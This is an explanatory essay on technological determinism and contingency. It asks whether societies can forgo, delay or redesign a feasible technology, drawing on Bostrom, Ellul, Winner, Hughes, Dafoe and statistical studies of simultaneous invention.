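# Technological determinism and contingency: can a feasible technology be forgone?

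## What does it mean to say that a technology cannot be forgone?

Technological determinists hold that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. They differ on how much room this leaves for deliberate choice, from almost none (hard determinism) to some (soft determinism). Many people who would accept neither label still agree that once people know how to build something useful, somebody will build it, and that a law, a moratorium or a private scruple can only delay it. Others stress contingency, the dependence of an outcome on choices or accidents that could have gone differently. They think institutions and luck help determine which technologies exist and what they look like. The two sides often misunderstand each other because people use words like "inevitable" and "unstoppable" for several different claims.

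How hard a technology is to forgo depends a good deal on how many people can build it, since all of them have to hold back. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the real history of the atomic bomb with an invented one in which everyone has the same capability. In the real history, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. The United States built the first one through the Manhattan Project, a very large state programme. By 2019 nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knew, no private group had ever had one. In the invented history, anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to close physics departments or confiscate glass. Bostrom expects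 either measure to fail because scientists abroad would rediscover the trick or a disgruntled employee would leak it.

### Feasible, forgone, delayed

A technology is feasible when people could build it with the knowledge, materials and resources available at a given time. To forgo a feasible technology is to choose to leave it unbuilt or unused indefinitely. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, similarly defines restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. A government that bans a technique for ten years and then licenses it has only delayed it. People also cannot forgo an invention that nobody has thought of, so weavers were not forgoing the flying shuttle during the roughly five thousand years they worked without it before its invention in 1733.

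The word "feasible" can make the question circular. Maas warns that when a state studies a weapon and drops it, later observers are apt to conclude that the weapon would never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Applied to every abandoned project, this reasoning makes it true by definition that nobody forgoes a feasible technology. The observers are sometimes right, and Maas grants that officials ended some programmes because they thought the technology unworkable or too expensive. But the evidence for that has to come from the engineering and the costs, because the fact that nobody built the weapon is no evidence either way.

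The word "indefinitely" also causes a problem, because nobody can observe an indefinite abstention. If people refuse a technology for eighty years and build it in the eighty-first, they have only delayed it. Historians can therefore find examples of long restraint, some with no end in sight, but can never show that restraint is permanent. This gives the determinist an advantage, because a prediction that somebody will eventually build a technology can be confirmed but, without a date, can never be refuted.

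### Four claims that share a word

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean any of these:

- **Existence:** somebody will build it at least once.
- **Timing:** it will arrive at about a certain date, whatever particular people do.
- **Form:** it will take a certain design.
- **Use:** it will become common.

In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay written about 2009 for The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, distinguishes two senses in which a technology can be "inevitable". In the first sense, an invention only has to exist once. Nearly everything is inevitable in this sense, because sooner or later "some mad tinkerer" will put together whatever can be put together, including jetpacks, underwater homes and cats that glow in the dark. Kelly calls this sense trivial. In the second sense, the technology must be generally adopted and have a momentum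 that carries it on regardless of what billions of people would freely choose. Male contraception, for example, will certainly be an option, according to Kelly, but may not become common.

The claim that a technology will exist does not seem trivial in every case. A tinkerer may manage to build a jetpack but not a uranium enrichment plant, so when a technology needs a state programme, the claim is a substantial prediction about what states will do. Existence also matters far more than adoption when a single working copy could do the damage, as with the bomb of glass and metal. Kelly's more demanding sense also combines being common with being inevitable, although a technology may become common because people chose it when they could have chosen otherwise.

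Kelly's test case is the picture phone, which had many false starts. A cartoon in the British magazine *Punch* showed one in 1878, two years after the telephone patent, and the German post office demonstrated working prototypes in 1938. Virginia Alvino Young (2020) recounts in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* that the American telephone company AT&T invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the idea between the 1940s and the 1960s. AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened a commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. In 1973 AT&T stopped trying to sell the service nationwide, and new versions failed in 1992 and 2000.

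When Kelly wrote the essay, he could video-call a daughter in Shanghai for free over Skype on a desktop computer, yet he observed that hardly anyone made such calls regularly. That observation is now out of date. ACMA's *How we communicate* (2026), a survey by the Australian communications regulator, found that 61 per cent of adults had made a video call through an app in the six months to June 2025. Only 12 per cent had made a call on a landline, the kind of network AT&T had designed its set for.

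The existence claim was true of the picture phone by 1938, and the use claim later came true, at least in Australia. AT&T was wrong about the date by decades and entirely wrong about the form. It is harder to say whether wide use *had* to come. The computer scientist Chris Harrison, whom Young interviewed in June 2020, credited the pandemic with the spread, because it gave a whole society a sudden need for a technology people already knew. Without the pandemic, the habit might have spread later or less widely, and we cannot tell from a survey of what people do now whether it would have.

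### Capability and form

The picture phone also shows why it matters whether someone is calling a capability inevitable, meaning what a technology lets people do, or a form, meaning a particular design that does it. As Kelly puts it, "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone isn't."

A forecaster who bets on a capability will usually do better than one who bets on a particular design, partly because a class of products fails only if every member of it fails. *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* distinguishes AT&T's Picturephone from video telephony in general. Suppose that twenty firms try to sell a video telephone, each with an independent nine in ten chance of failing. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent.

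However, the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. They can instead all fail for a shared reason, such as a law that binds every firm or a public that does not want the product. Restraint has to create such a reason if it is to stop a capability and not just one version of it.

Much also depends on how broadly one describes the capability. "Some way to talk at a distance" is a very safe prediction, but "a screen and camera on the telephone line" was a bad one. Determinists can nearly always rescue a failed forecast by broadening the description, and critics can refute almost any forecast by narrowing it, so both should settle on a description before they look at the historical record.

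### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's earlier paper *The Future of Humanity* (2009) worded the existence claim precisely and named it the technological completion conjecture. It states that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints, which is much broader than "feasible" because it includes technologies that nobody can build yet. "Important basic" narrows the claim, which covers capabilities rather than designs. People often drop these qualifications. For example, *Technological completion conjecture*, a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, states that humanity will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of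 physics allow, which is a bolder claim and harder to defend.

Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where one pours decides where the piles rise first, but if one keeps pouring, the box fills up. He suggests that in practice people either come upon a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. If that is right, progress elsewhere tends to make a technology less like the bomb in its real history and more like the bomb in the invented one. What once took a state programme comes within reach of more and more people, all of whom would have to hold back. But the comparison leaves out people who try to keep a corner of the box covered, so we cannot use it to judge whether they would succeed.

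Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible capability might be so difficult that no amount of effort achieves it, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research continues. The second case is forgoing a technology, so the conjecture amounts to a prediction that people will not permanently forgo anything important while research continues.

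The condition about effort sets aside the possibility of stopping all research. In the later paper, Bostrom rejects that option as hardly realistic, and as a catastrophe if it were achieved, since it would mean permanent stagnation. Bostrom still recommends forgoing particular dangerous lines of work, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium. This is consistent with the conjecture, which does not specify when people obtain a capability, in what order, who gets it first or under what laws. Bostrom adds that having a capability does not imply using it. Bostrom also allows in the 2009 paper that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or there might have been only a slow trickle of invention. Matt Clancy reaches a similar view in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* (2022), an essay on the economics of innovation. Clancy thinks policy can probably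 do a lot to change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but suspects that the major paradigms turn up eventually in one way or another.

### Nobody will, or nobody can

The claim that nobody can forgo a technology is about ability, and it is harder to establish than the prediction that nobody will. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, David Estlund (2011) holds that people are able to do something if and only if they would tend to succeed at it if they tried and kept trying. Brian Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, quotes an older example of Estlund's, dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which is easy even though you will almost certainly never do it. Even someone who cannot bring himself to act may be able to. Estlund later gives the case of Bill, who cannot bring himself to take his rubbish out but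 is able to carry it.

Estlund is discussing individuals and duties of justice, but developing a technology can involve many groups. Any laboratory can stop its own work, and if every laboratory in the world stopped, the technology would not be developed. So everybody together can always refrain, even from the bomb of glass and metal. The useful question is whether a specific group, such as one government or an alliance of ten, would tend to succeed if it tried to stop everyone else. "We can't stop it" is therefore neither true nor false until the speaker says who "we" are. One government or an alliance of ten would plainly fail to stop the bomb of glass and metal, but it is much less clear that they would fail to stop a bomb that needs enriched uranium.

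A confident prediction can also allow that people choose. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, as saying that the socialist revolution, in so far as it is inevitable, is so "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do". Many arguments that a technology will come likewise rest on the premise that firms and states will build it because doing so is in their interest. Such an argument is only as good as its account of those interests, which a tax, a treaty or a change in public taste can alter.

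The prediction still matters when the stronger claim fails. Estlund says bluntly that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. Carey accommodates both points by arguing that judgements of feasibility have more than one use. Yes-or-no judgements settle whether anyone could have a duty to do something, while judgements of degree help people choose among plans. Thus a government that thinks a ban on some weapon has a one-in-five chance of holding should prepare for the weapon, but its estimate does not show that the ban is impossible or that states which break it are blameless.

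### What a case about restraint has to establish

The purpose of restraint determines which of the four claims matters. Someone who wants a capability never to exist, because even one instance would be too dangerous, has to deny the existence claim for every form the capability could take. Campaigners against widespread use can accept that prototypes will appear, since only the use claim, if true, would rule out their goal. People who want a safer design need only the form claim to be false.

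People who want to delay a technology need only show that their own actions can change when it arrives. The completion conjecture does not refute them even if it is true. As Bostrom notes, if people were certain to develop every technology they could, it would still matter when each one came and in what order. An opponent who wants to prove all restraint useless therefore has to defend more than the existence claim, which is the easiest of the four to defend. The opponent also has to show that the people who would exercise restraint cannot change the technology's date, design or extent of use.

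## Which version of technological determinism rules out restraint?

Technological determinism claims both that technology follows its own course and that it shapes society. Only the first claim could rule out restraint. If the second is true, people have more reason to choose technologies carefully.

The best-known strong version of technological determinism is mostly about technology's effects on society. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner defines it as the view that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of all its social life, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. Both claims could be true in a country whose citizens voted on every invention, so this version doesn't rule out restraint.

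In *Does Technology Drive History?*, edited with Leo Marx, the historian Merritt Roe Smith (1994) draws a separate distinction between "hard" and "soft" determinism, which he treats as two ends of a scale. At the hard end, technology itself has the power to bring about change. At the soft end, it influences events through a complex mix of economic, political and cultural causes. Hard determinism would rule out restraint if it were true. Under soft determinism, whether restraint is possible depends on how strong technology's influence is in a given case.

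### Which views are really determinist?

Bruce Bimber, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection, distinguished three views called determinism and asked which of them deserve the name. Nomological (law-like) determinism is the view that technology develops in a fixed way and that societies have to follow. Normative determinism is the view that people have come to judge technology by efficiency and productivity alone, so that ethical and political objections no longer count. The unintended-consequences view is that nobody can foresee what a technology will do once it is in use.

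Bimber concluded that only the nomological view is both technological and determinist. On the normative view, the trouble comes from standards that people hold and could give up. On the unintended-consequences view, the future is uncertain rather than fixed. This may make it hard to know which technologies to forgo, but it doesn't make people unable to forgo them. Even the nomological view is purely technological only if "technology" is defined narrowly as physical artefacts. If the term also covers the way a factory organises its workers, then social arrangements are among the causes.

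Hardly any historian of technology accepts nomological determinism, the version that would rule out restraint by definition. Taylor Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, is unsure whether anybody outside the popular media does. The versions that do have defenders leave more room for restraint, though they differ on where.

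### A fixed sequence

The economist Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) comes closest to proposing a law of technical development. He held that the conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his account, the steam mill comes after the hand mill because it is the next stage, and no society can reach nuclear power before it has passed through the age of electricity.

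Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence and called them merely suggestive. Several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Technology also seems to advance without leaps, since nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. Finally, Heilbroner thought many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology will be able to do in twenty-five or even fifty years. This last point is weak until somebody checks the predictions, and one of his own footnotes refers to a catalogue of "chastening mistakes".

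The explanation is stronger than the evidence. Knowledge limits what people can build in any period, because they can hardly build what nobody understands. Material skill limits it too. A useful steam engine requires large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great difficulty getting a piston to fit. Other industries must also be able to adapt their products to the new machine, which takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital that accumulates slowly.

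These constraints limit how early a technology can come, but not how late it comes or whether it comes at all. Heilbroner accepted this, and claimed a fixed sequence only for societies that are interested in developing productive technology. He also accepted that rewards and policies affect where technology advances. Interchangeable parts, for example, appeared first in France and then independently in England, but did not take hold in either country because of a lack of government interest or market stimulus. They succeeded in the United States, which had government support, high labour costs and no guild traditions.

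A fixed sequence can even help people who want to forgo a technology. If nobody can build it without first mastering another, whoever controls the earlier technology also controls the later one. For example, a government that wants to prevent atomic bombs can watch for plants that enrich uranium. This does not work when the earlier technology is one nobody would give up, such as electricity.

Knowing the sequence also reveals little about the form each technology will take. Heilbroner cites the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways of controlling birth. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that invention is orderly, but they also suggest that people who reject one design will often have others to choose from. That helps anyone who wants a safer design, but it makes preventing the capability altogether harder.

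In 1994, Heilbroner returned to the subject and gave more weight to the mutual influence of technology and society. In a passage that Dotson quotes, Heilbroner recommends the idea that machines make history only if readers keep in mind the "socioeconomic meaning" of "history". The original essay was already milder than its reputation. In it, Heilbroner borrowed the phrase "soft determinism" from William James and concluded that determinism was the problem of one historical period, in which markets and science had unleashed technical change while the means of controlling it were "still rudimentary". On this view, people lack control because they lack the institutions for it, and Heilbroner expected future societies to control technology more deliberately.

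### Technology out of control

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, seems at first to leave less room for restraint. His subject in *The Technological Society* was *la technique*, all the efficient methods, machines and organisations on which modern life depends. Ellul argued that technique grows by itself as many people's small improvements combine, until at a certain stage "whoever attacked the problem would find the solution".

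Winner shows that this argument is conditional. Technique grows by itself if people everywhere are willing to look for and use innovations, every technical field has an organised community working on it, and there are existing techniques to modify and combine. Ellul thought all three conditions held. If people became less willing, or governments stopped supporting some of the communities, the conclusion would no longer follow.

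Ellul was also making a claim about technique as a whole. He allowed that any single technique may run into barriers and, as Winner points out, did not deny that governments choose which research to pay for. He thought that such choices made no difference to the total. A lasting ban on one weapon is therefore consistent with his determinism, because the engineers can work on something else. This is discouraging for people who want to slow technology in general, but it gives no reason to think that they cannot forgo a particular technology. To reach that conclusion, one would have to add something like Bostrom's suggestion that general progress eventually makes every neglected capability easy to obtain.

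Winner thinks Ellul was wrong to treat science and technique as identical, and to describe discovery as a smooth accumulation when historians have found conflict and changes of direction. Winner also thinks Ellul failed to distinguish what happens in the laboratory from what happens when people put discoveries to work. This last mistake is the most serious for restraint, because it merges the claim that a technology will exist with the claim that people will use it.

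Winner denies that outcomes are inevitable "in any absolute sense", but still takes Ellul's worry seriously because people so rarely try to stop. In 1954 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, told a US security board how he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. He said the 1949 programme made so little technical sense that one could argue against having the bomb even if it could work, but the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". If Oppenheimer's reaction is typical, people who want to forgo a technology would do well to decide before anyone has a technically appealing design.

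Winner suggests the name "technological drift" for the general condition in which many people introduce many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and the combined effects go beyond anything they planned. Nobody could have foreseen some of these effects. People could have foreseen and limited others, such as the rising noise of cities, but did not. Until shortly before Winner wrote, hardly anyone had thought of taking precautions when a new technology came into use. This is much better evidence that people *will* not hold back than that they *cannot*, because people who have seldom tried to hold back show little about whether they could.

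### Momentum

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, argued that society's control over a large technical system depends on the system's age and size. In such systems, machines, companies, laws and trained people all depend on one another. While a system is young, inventors, investors and regulators can still shape it. As it grows, it acquires what Hughes called momentum. Companies have invested in equipment that has no other use, engineers have built careers on the system, and customers have arranged their lives around it. At that stage the system shapes society more than society shapes it. Hughes thought a mature system could still be stopped, but only with great effort.

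This suggests acting early, but *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology (2019)* describes a dilemma that David Collingridge, who wrote on the social control of technology, made well known. While a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harms. Once it is widespread, changing it is expensive and opponents of change have an unfair advantage. The dilemma is worst when the harms appear only after years of use, and matters less for something like a nerve gas, whose purpose is obvious from the start.

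For a technology of the first kind, even a short delay can be useful if someone uses it to learn about the harms while the system is still small. Delaying after the system has matured costs more and achieves less.

### Competition between societies

So far nothing explains why a society that sees a danger and decides to hold back would be unable to keep to its decision. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, offered an explanation in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Dafoe noted that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" critically, to dismiss other people's claims, and proposed using it for a family of claims that put greater emphasis on technology's autonomy and on its power to shape society. In this typology, determinism is a matter of degree, and a writer can think technology is very powerful without thinking it is very autonomous.

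Dafoe then asked under what conditions determinist claims are likely to hold, and answered mainly that it depends on the scale of analysis. A historian who follows one company for five years will find engineers arguing, managers changing their minds and rival designs that nearly won. Someone who compares continents over several centuries may find that few of these differences lasted. Both can be right, so case studies full of choices do not refute a claim about the long run, and such a claim does not show that a government is powerless this decade.

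Dafoe's proposed mechanism, "military-economic adaptationism", explains why choices might wash out in this way. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Several societies compete for wealth and security, and no authority above them decides which technologies they may adopt.
2. A new technology makes the societies that use it richer or stronger in war.
3. Societies respond differently. Some adopt it, and others decline for moral, religious or political reasons.
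4. The adopters gain on the others. They conquer them, outproduce them or take their trade, and some societies that had declined now adopt the technology to protect themselves.
5. Eventually most of the surviving societies have the technology, along with the institutions needed to run it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI, summarises Dafoe as arguing that everyone may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a while, but competition still constrains the outcome at a large scale. It also quotes MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who write more bluntly that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

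None of the five steps requires technology to have laws of its own or people to lack free will. Dafoe regards the mechanism as a special case of a more general theory in which societies and their technologies evolve by selection. In this theory, selection can come from military and economic competition, but it can also come from consumers' tastes or political movements, and then the result depends more on what people happen to value.

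How long selection takes depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose the adopters begin with a tenth of the world's output, and the ratio of their output to everyone else's rises by 1 per cent a year. After *t* years the ratio is (1/9) × 1.01^*t*, so the adopters have about 23 per cent of world output after one century and 94 per cent after five. If the ratio rises by only 0.1 per cent a year, they have about 11 per cent after one century and 15 per cent after five. These numbers are invented, and real advantages do not stay constant for so long, but the example shows that a society can decline a technology that gives a real advantage and still have a long time before selection takes effect.

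The mechanism is thus weaker when a technology gives only a small advantage, and some technologies give no competitive advantage at all. Lacking male contraception, for example, does not make a country lose wars, so its citizens are free to use it or not. Other technologies harm the society that adopts them, so competition favours societies that decline them.

Weak rivalry can also make restraint possible. A remote country may be able to decline a useful weapon because nobody is near enough to exploit its weakness. A country with a large lead may be able to decline it too, if its rivals could not catch up even by adopting the weapon first. Each country is protected only while its distance or lead lasts.

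Enforceable agreements remove step 1. A society that declines a technology suffers mainly because others have not declined it, so if all decline it together, none falls behind. Each still has a motive to cheat, so the parties must be able to detect cheating and penalize it enough to outweigh the gain. This is much easier with an enrichment plant than with Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass and metal.

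Competition can select only among things that exist, so the mechanism also has a gap when nobody has built the technology yet. A government that is first to pursue an expensive new weapon usually does so because of what it expects its rivals to do, and it may be mistaken. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written chiefly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. The letter helped bring about the Manhattan Project, whose purpose was to build a bomb before Germany did. Yet the Germans never mounted a sustained effort, as the historian G. Pascal Zachary recounts in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). Better intelligence can change such an expectation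 without anyone first losing a war.

According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the historian Alex Roland goes further in *War and Technology* (2016), arguing that even the development of military technologies is not inevitable and that people can resist the historical forces around them. Dafoe could agree about any particular weapon over a few decades, but the two would disagree about whether such resistance can last among close rivals when the weapon gives a large advantage.

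Determinism obstructs restraint most in that case, because a society cannot escape the competition merely by changing its own values. Even then, it is an obstacle only to holding back alone and indefinitely. The table shows what each version implies for someone who wants to forgo, delay or redesign a single technology.

| Version | Forgoing | Delaying | Redesigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard determinism | Impossible | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
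| Heilbroner's fixed sequence | Possible, and easier if an earlier stage can be blocked | Possible | Possible within the limits of knowledge and skill |
| Ellul's self-growing technique | Possible for one technique, while the whole keeps growing | Possible for one technique | Possible, but people favour the most efficient design |
| Winner's drift | Possible but seldom tried | Possible but seldom tried | Possible where people look for the effects in advance |
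| Hughes's momentum | Easier while the system is young | Most useful while the system is young | Cheap early, expensive late |
| Dafoe's competition | Hard to sustain alone against close rivals, possible by enforceable agreement | Possible, for longer if the advantage is small | Possible if the new design keeps most of the advantage |

### Does the belief discourage choice?

Some critics care less about whether determinism is true than about how it affects people who believe it. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology whom Dotson quotes, wrote in 2008 that determinism survives as part of a public discourse that places technology "beyond political intervention and control". Dotson calls it a "governing mentality", a set of half-examined assumptions that makes some choices seem unthinkable. Citizens who think technology takes its own course expect their government only to help them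 adapt. If the government does only that, technology does take its own course, and the citizens conclude they were right.

Dotson's main example is the word "agribusiness". In the mid-twentieth century, powerful people in the United States used it to present large industrial farms as the next stage of progress. This helped shift farm policy towards subsidies for corporations, which advocates of local farming still contend with. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) makes a similar complaint about researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems. It argues that when they accept a future shaped by AI as inevitable, they limit themselves to moderating or delaying its harms.

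Scholarly refutations of technological determinism have done little to change popular belief in it. In an article in Technology and Society, Zachary quotes an essay from about 25 years earlier, in which Winner complained that academic theories of choice and contingency are useful for reconstructing the past but "seem distinctly impotent" on matters that people face now. Winner observed that most people outside the field still believed they had to scramble to catch up with technologies whose course was beyond deliberation. Zachary thinks nothing fundamental has changed since.

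But a belief can be discouraging and still be true, so showing that determinism is false takes a separate argument. Dotson argues that if people had to build whatever was feasible, history would not contain so many promising technologies that failed. This refutes the claim that people will build and keep everything they can. It does not address Dafoe's claim, which concerns only technologies that give a competitive advantage, or Bostrom's conjecture, which covers only important basic capabilities.

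The critics are more convincing when they warn about evidence. A forecast that everyone will adopt a technology, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can influence what it predicts, because the people involved may hear it. If companies invest because they have been told that a technology is unstoppable, their investment is poor evidence that it was. One way to judge how far an outcome depends on the belief is to ask what would happen to somebody who did not share it. A ministry that doubts whether industrial farms are the next stage of progress can write a different subsidy law. But a state that rejects determinism and gives up a decisive weapon while its neighbours keep theirs may still lose the next war.

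## Do simultaneous inventions show that inventions are inevitable?

Heilbroner's first piece of evidence for a fixed sequence was that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Sociologists call this multiple discovery when the people work independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. It seems that if Bell had died young, people would have had telephones anyway. Many writers have gone further and concluded that the telephone was inevitable.

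### The lists

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of simultaneous invention in their paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. They collected the cases from histories of the sciences and of mechanical invention, as *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) recounts. The list includes the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace), and the steamboat (five people).

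Ogburn and Thomas knew their list was rough. Historians disagreed about who had done what, and one person's contribution was often more complete than another's. The two left out the circulation of the blood because they thought Cesalpino and Harvey had contributed such different things. Yet they kept the nebular hypothesis, although Laplace had worked it out in more scientific detail than Kant. They also credited the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about eighteen centuries apart.

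Most of the entries concern science rather than technology. Only 13 are listed under mechanical invention, though the telephone and some other devices appear under electricity and physics. The distinction matters because Neptune already existed and any astronomer with good enough data could find it, while a sewing machine exists only if somebody wants one enough to build it.

The process for making aluminium is one of the clearest cases of simultaneous invention in technology. The metal is abundant in the earth's crust but binds tightly to oxygen. In the early 1880s chemists extracted it with sodium, which was expensive. They could in principle have used an electric current instead, but alumina, the oxide of aluminium, melts only above 2,000 °C. Charles Martin Hall, a 22-year-old graduate of Oberlin College in Ohio, found that alumina dissolves in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, at about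 1,000 °C. On 23 February 1886 he passed a current through the solution and obtained small beads of aluminium. Exactly two months later Paul Héroult, who was 23 and knew nothing of Hall, applied for a French patent on essentially the same process. Héroult applied for an American patent before Hall, but American law then gave priority to whoever had invented first, and Hall could prove the February date.

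If Hall had given up chemistry, the process would have arrived only a few weeks or months later. He and Héroult even chose the same solvent, cryolite, probably because few other substances dissolve alumina so well. They found the process at about the same time because both could read the same published chemistry, dynamos had recently made large currents affordable, and anyone who made aluminium cheaply could expect to sell it. Ogburn and Thomas's entry also names the Cowles brothers, whose electric furnace of 1885 made aluminium alloys rather than the pure metal. So even here the number of inventors depends on what counts as the same invention.

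### Merton's reversal

The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that the lists of multiples, or discoveries made independently by more than one person, were much too short. He thought that single discoveries needed a special explanation, although most people regard them as normal and multiples as curious coincidences. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him as saying that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples".

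Merton's main reason was that many multiples go unrecorded. Henry Cavendish left discoveries unpublished at his death, and other people later made them again. Rivals also tend to stop once somebody has beaten them. In *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who described dropping a set of questions after seeing that several authors had begun to follow the same line. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also pointed to scientists' concern for priority. People would have little reason to rush to publish if they thought nobody else could make their discovery.

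Merton still thought talent mattered. In his account, a scientific genius does the work that a considerable number of lesser scientists would otherwise have done between them, so losing a genius would delay science without changing what scientists eventually discovered.

The argument about hidden multiples is a good reason to think that any count of multiples is too low. But it does not show that every discovery with a single discoverer would otherwise have been a multiple, because a rival who gave up might have failed anyway. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". That is a weakness as well as a strength, since one can describe any such discovery as a multiple that somebody forestalled.

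### The same invention, or a similar one?

The more loosely an invention is described, the more inventors it has, so simultaneous inventions are very common among vague ideas and much rarer among working products. Danny Hillis, an inventor Kelly interviewed, estimated that tens of thousands of people might think of the same possible invention at the same time. By his estimate, fewer than one in ten of them imagine how it could work, one in ten of those think through the details, and one in ten of those get a design to work for long. Usually only one person makes the invention catch on.

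Einstein's special theory of relativity shows how hard it can be to say whether two people have made the same discovery. Hendrik Lorentz had found much of the mathematics by 1905, and a Nobel laureate proposed that he and Einstein share a prize for it. But Lorentz still believed in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and Einstein's theory did not need it. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thinks somebody else would have produced the theory, but not for at least ten years.

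Simultaneous inventions also have shared causes. As Brooke notes, Darwin and Wallace both came from an island "riven with industrial competition", both remembered reading Malthus on population at a critical moment, and both worked after an anonymous bestseller of 1844 had made evolution a topic of public discussion. Their agreement is good evidence that someone other than Darwin with this background could find natural selection, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened in a society without Malthus or industrial competition.

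### How many inventions does nobody make?

The lists have another gap, because nobody can list the inventions that people could have made and did not. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) why this matters. Price imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded men who each reach up at random for one. Several hands will meet on some apples, and no hand will touch others. If each possible invention has an average of *m* independent discoverers in some period, and each discoverer is a matter of chance, then the share of inventions with exactly *k* discoverers follows a Poisson distribution:

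P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

| Average number of discoverers | Found by nobody | Found by one person | Found by two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Historians see only the last two columns. When the average is 1, about 42 per cent of the inventions made are multiples (26 out of 63), yet people still miss more than a third of what they could have invented. When the average is 3, they miss only about 5 per cent. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with many missed inventions, so anyone arguing for inevitability needs to know the average.

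The multiples themselves give some information about the average, *m*, because in this model the number of inventions with three discoverers divided by the number with two equals *m*/3. A list should therefore have one triple for every three doubles if the average is 1, and as many triples as doubles if it is 3. Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, for a total of 1,546 cases, and found that the numbers of doubles, triples and so on followed a Poisson curve.

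However, we cannot infer from a good fit how many inventions were never made. Simonton later simulated six versions of the model, adding complications such as researchers who hear about one another's successes and failures. All six produced the same pattern of multiples, but they gave different numbers for the discoveries that nobody made.

The simple model also assumes that discoverers work independently. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post that applies a Poisson model to mathematical proofs, notes that isolation was much more common before e-mail and good international telephone lines. The model also assumes that every invention is equally attractive, which recent evidence suggests is wrong.

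Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples among 12,564 influential papers from 1900 to 2020. They chose papers that later scientists tended to cite without also citing the earlier work those papers built on. They treated two such papers as solutions to the same problem if both had the same most-cited reference. The number of solutions per problem had a long tail: a few problems had far more solutions than a Poisson distribution allows. The same was true of Merton's list, Simonton's list and a database of proteins.

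Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. But a long tail in the number of discoverers per invention suggests that people miss more inventions than the simple model implies. If half of all possible inventions have an average of 1.9 discoverers and the other half have an average of 0.1, the overall average is still 1, but 53 per cent of all the inventions go undiscovered, including 90 per cent of those in the second half.

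Their method also overstates how independent some of the solutions were. For the double helix of DNA, they pair James Watson and Francis Crick with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results before they published. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, used citation patterns to find 18,417 papers that looked like simultaneous discoveries, and then checked 80 cases. Only 34 were independent discoveries, and in another 30 the same authors had split one discovery between papers.

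### How often does a backup exist?

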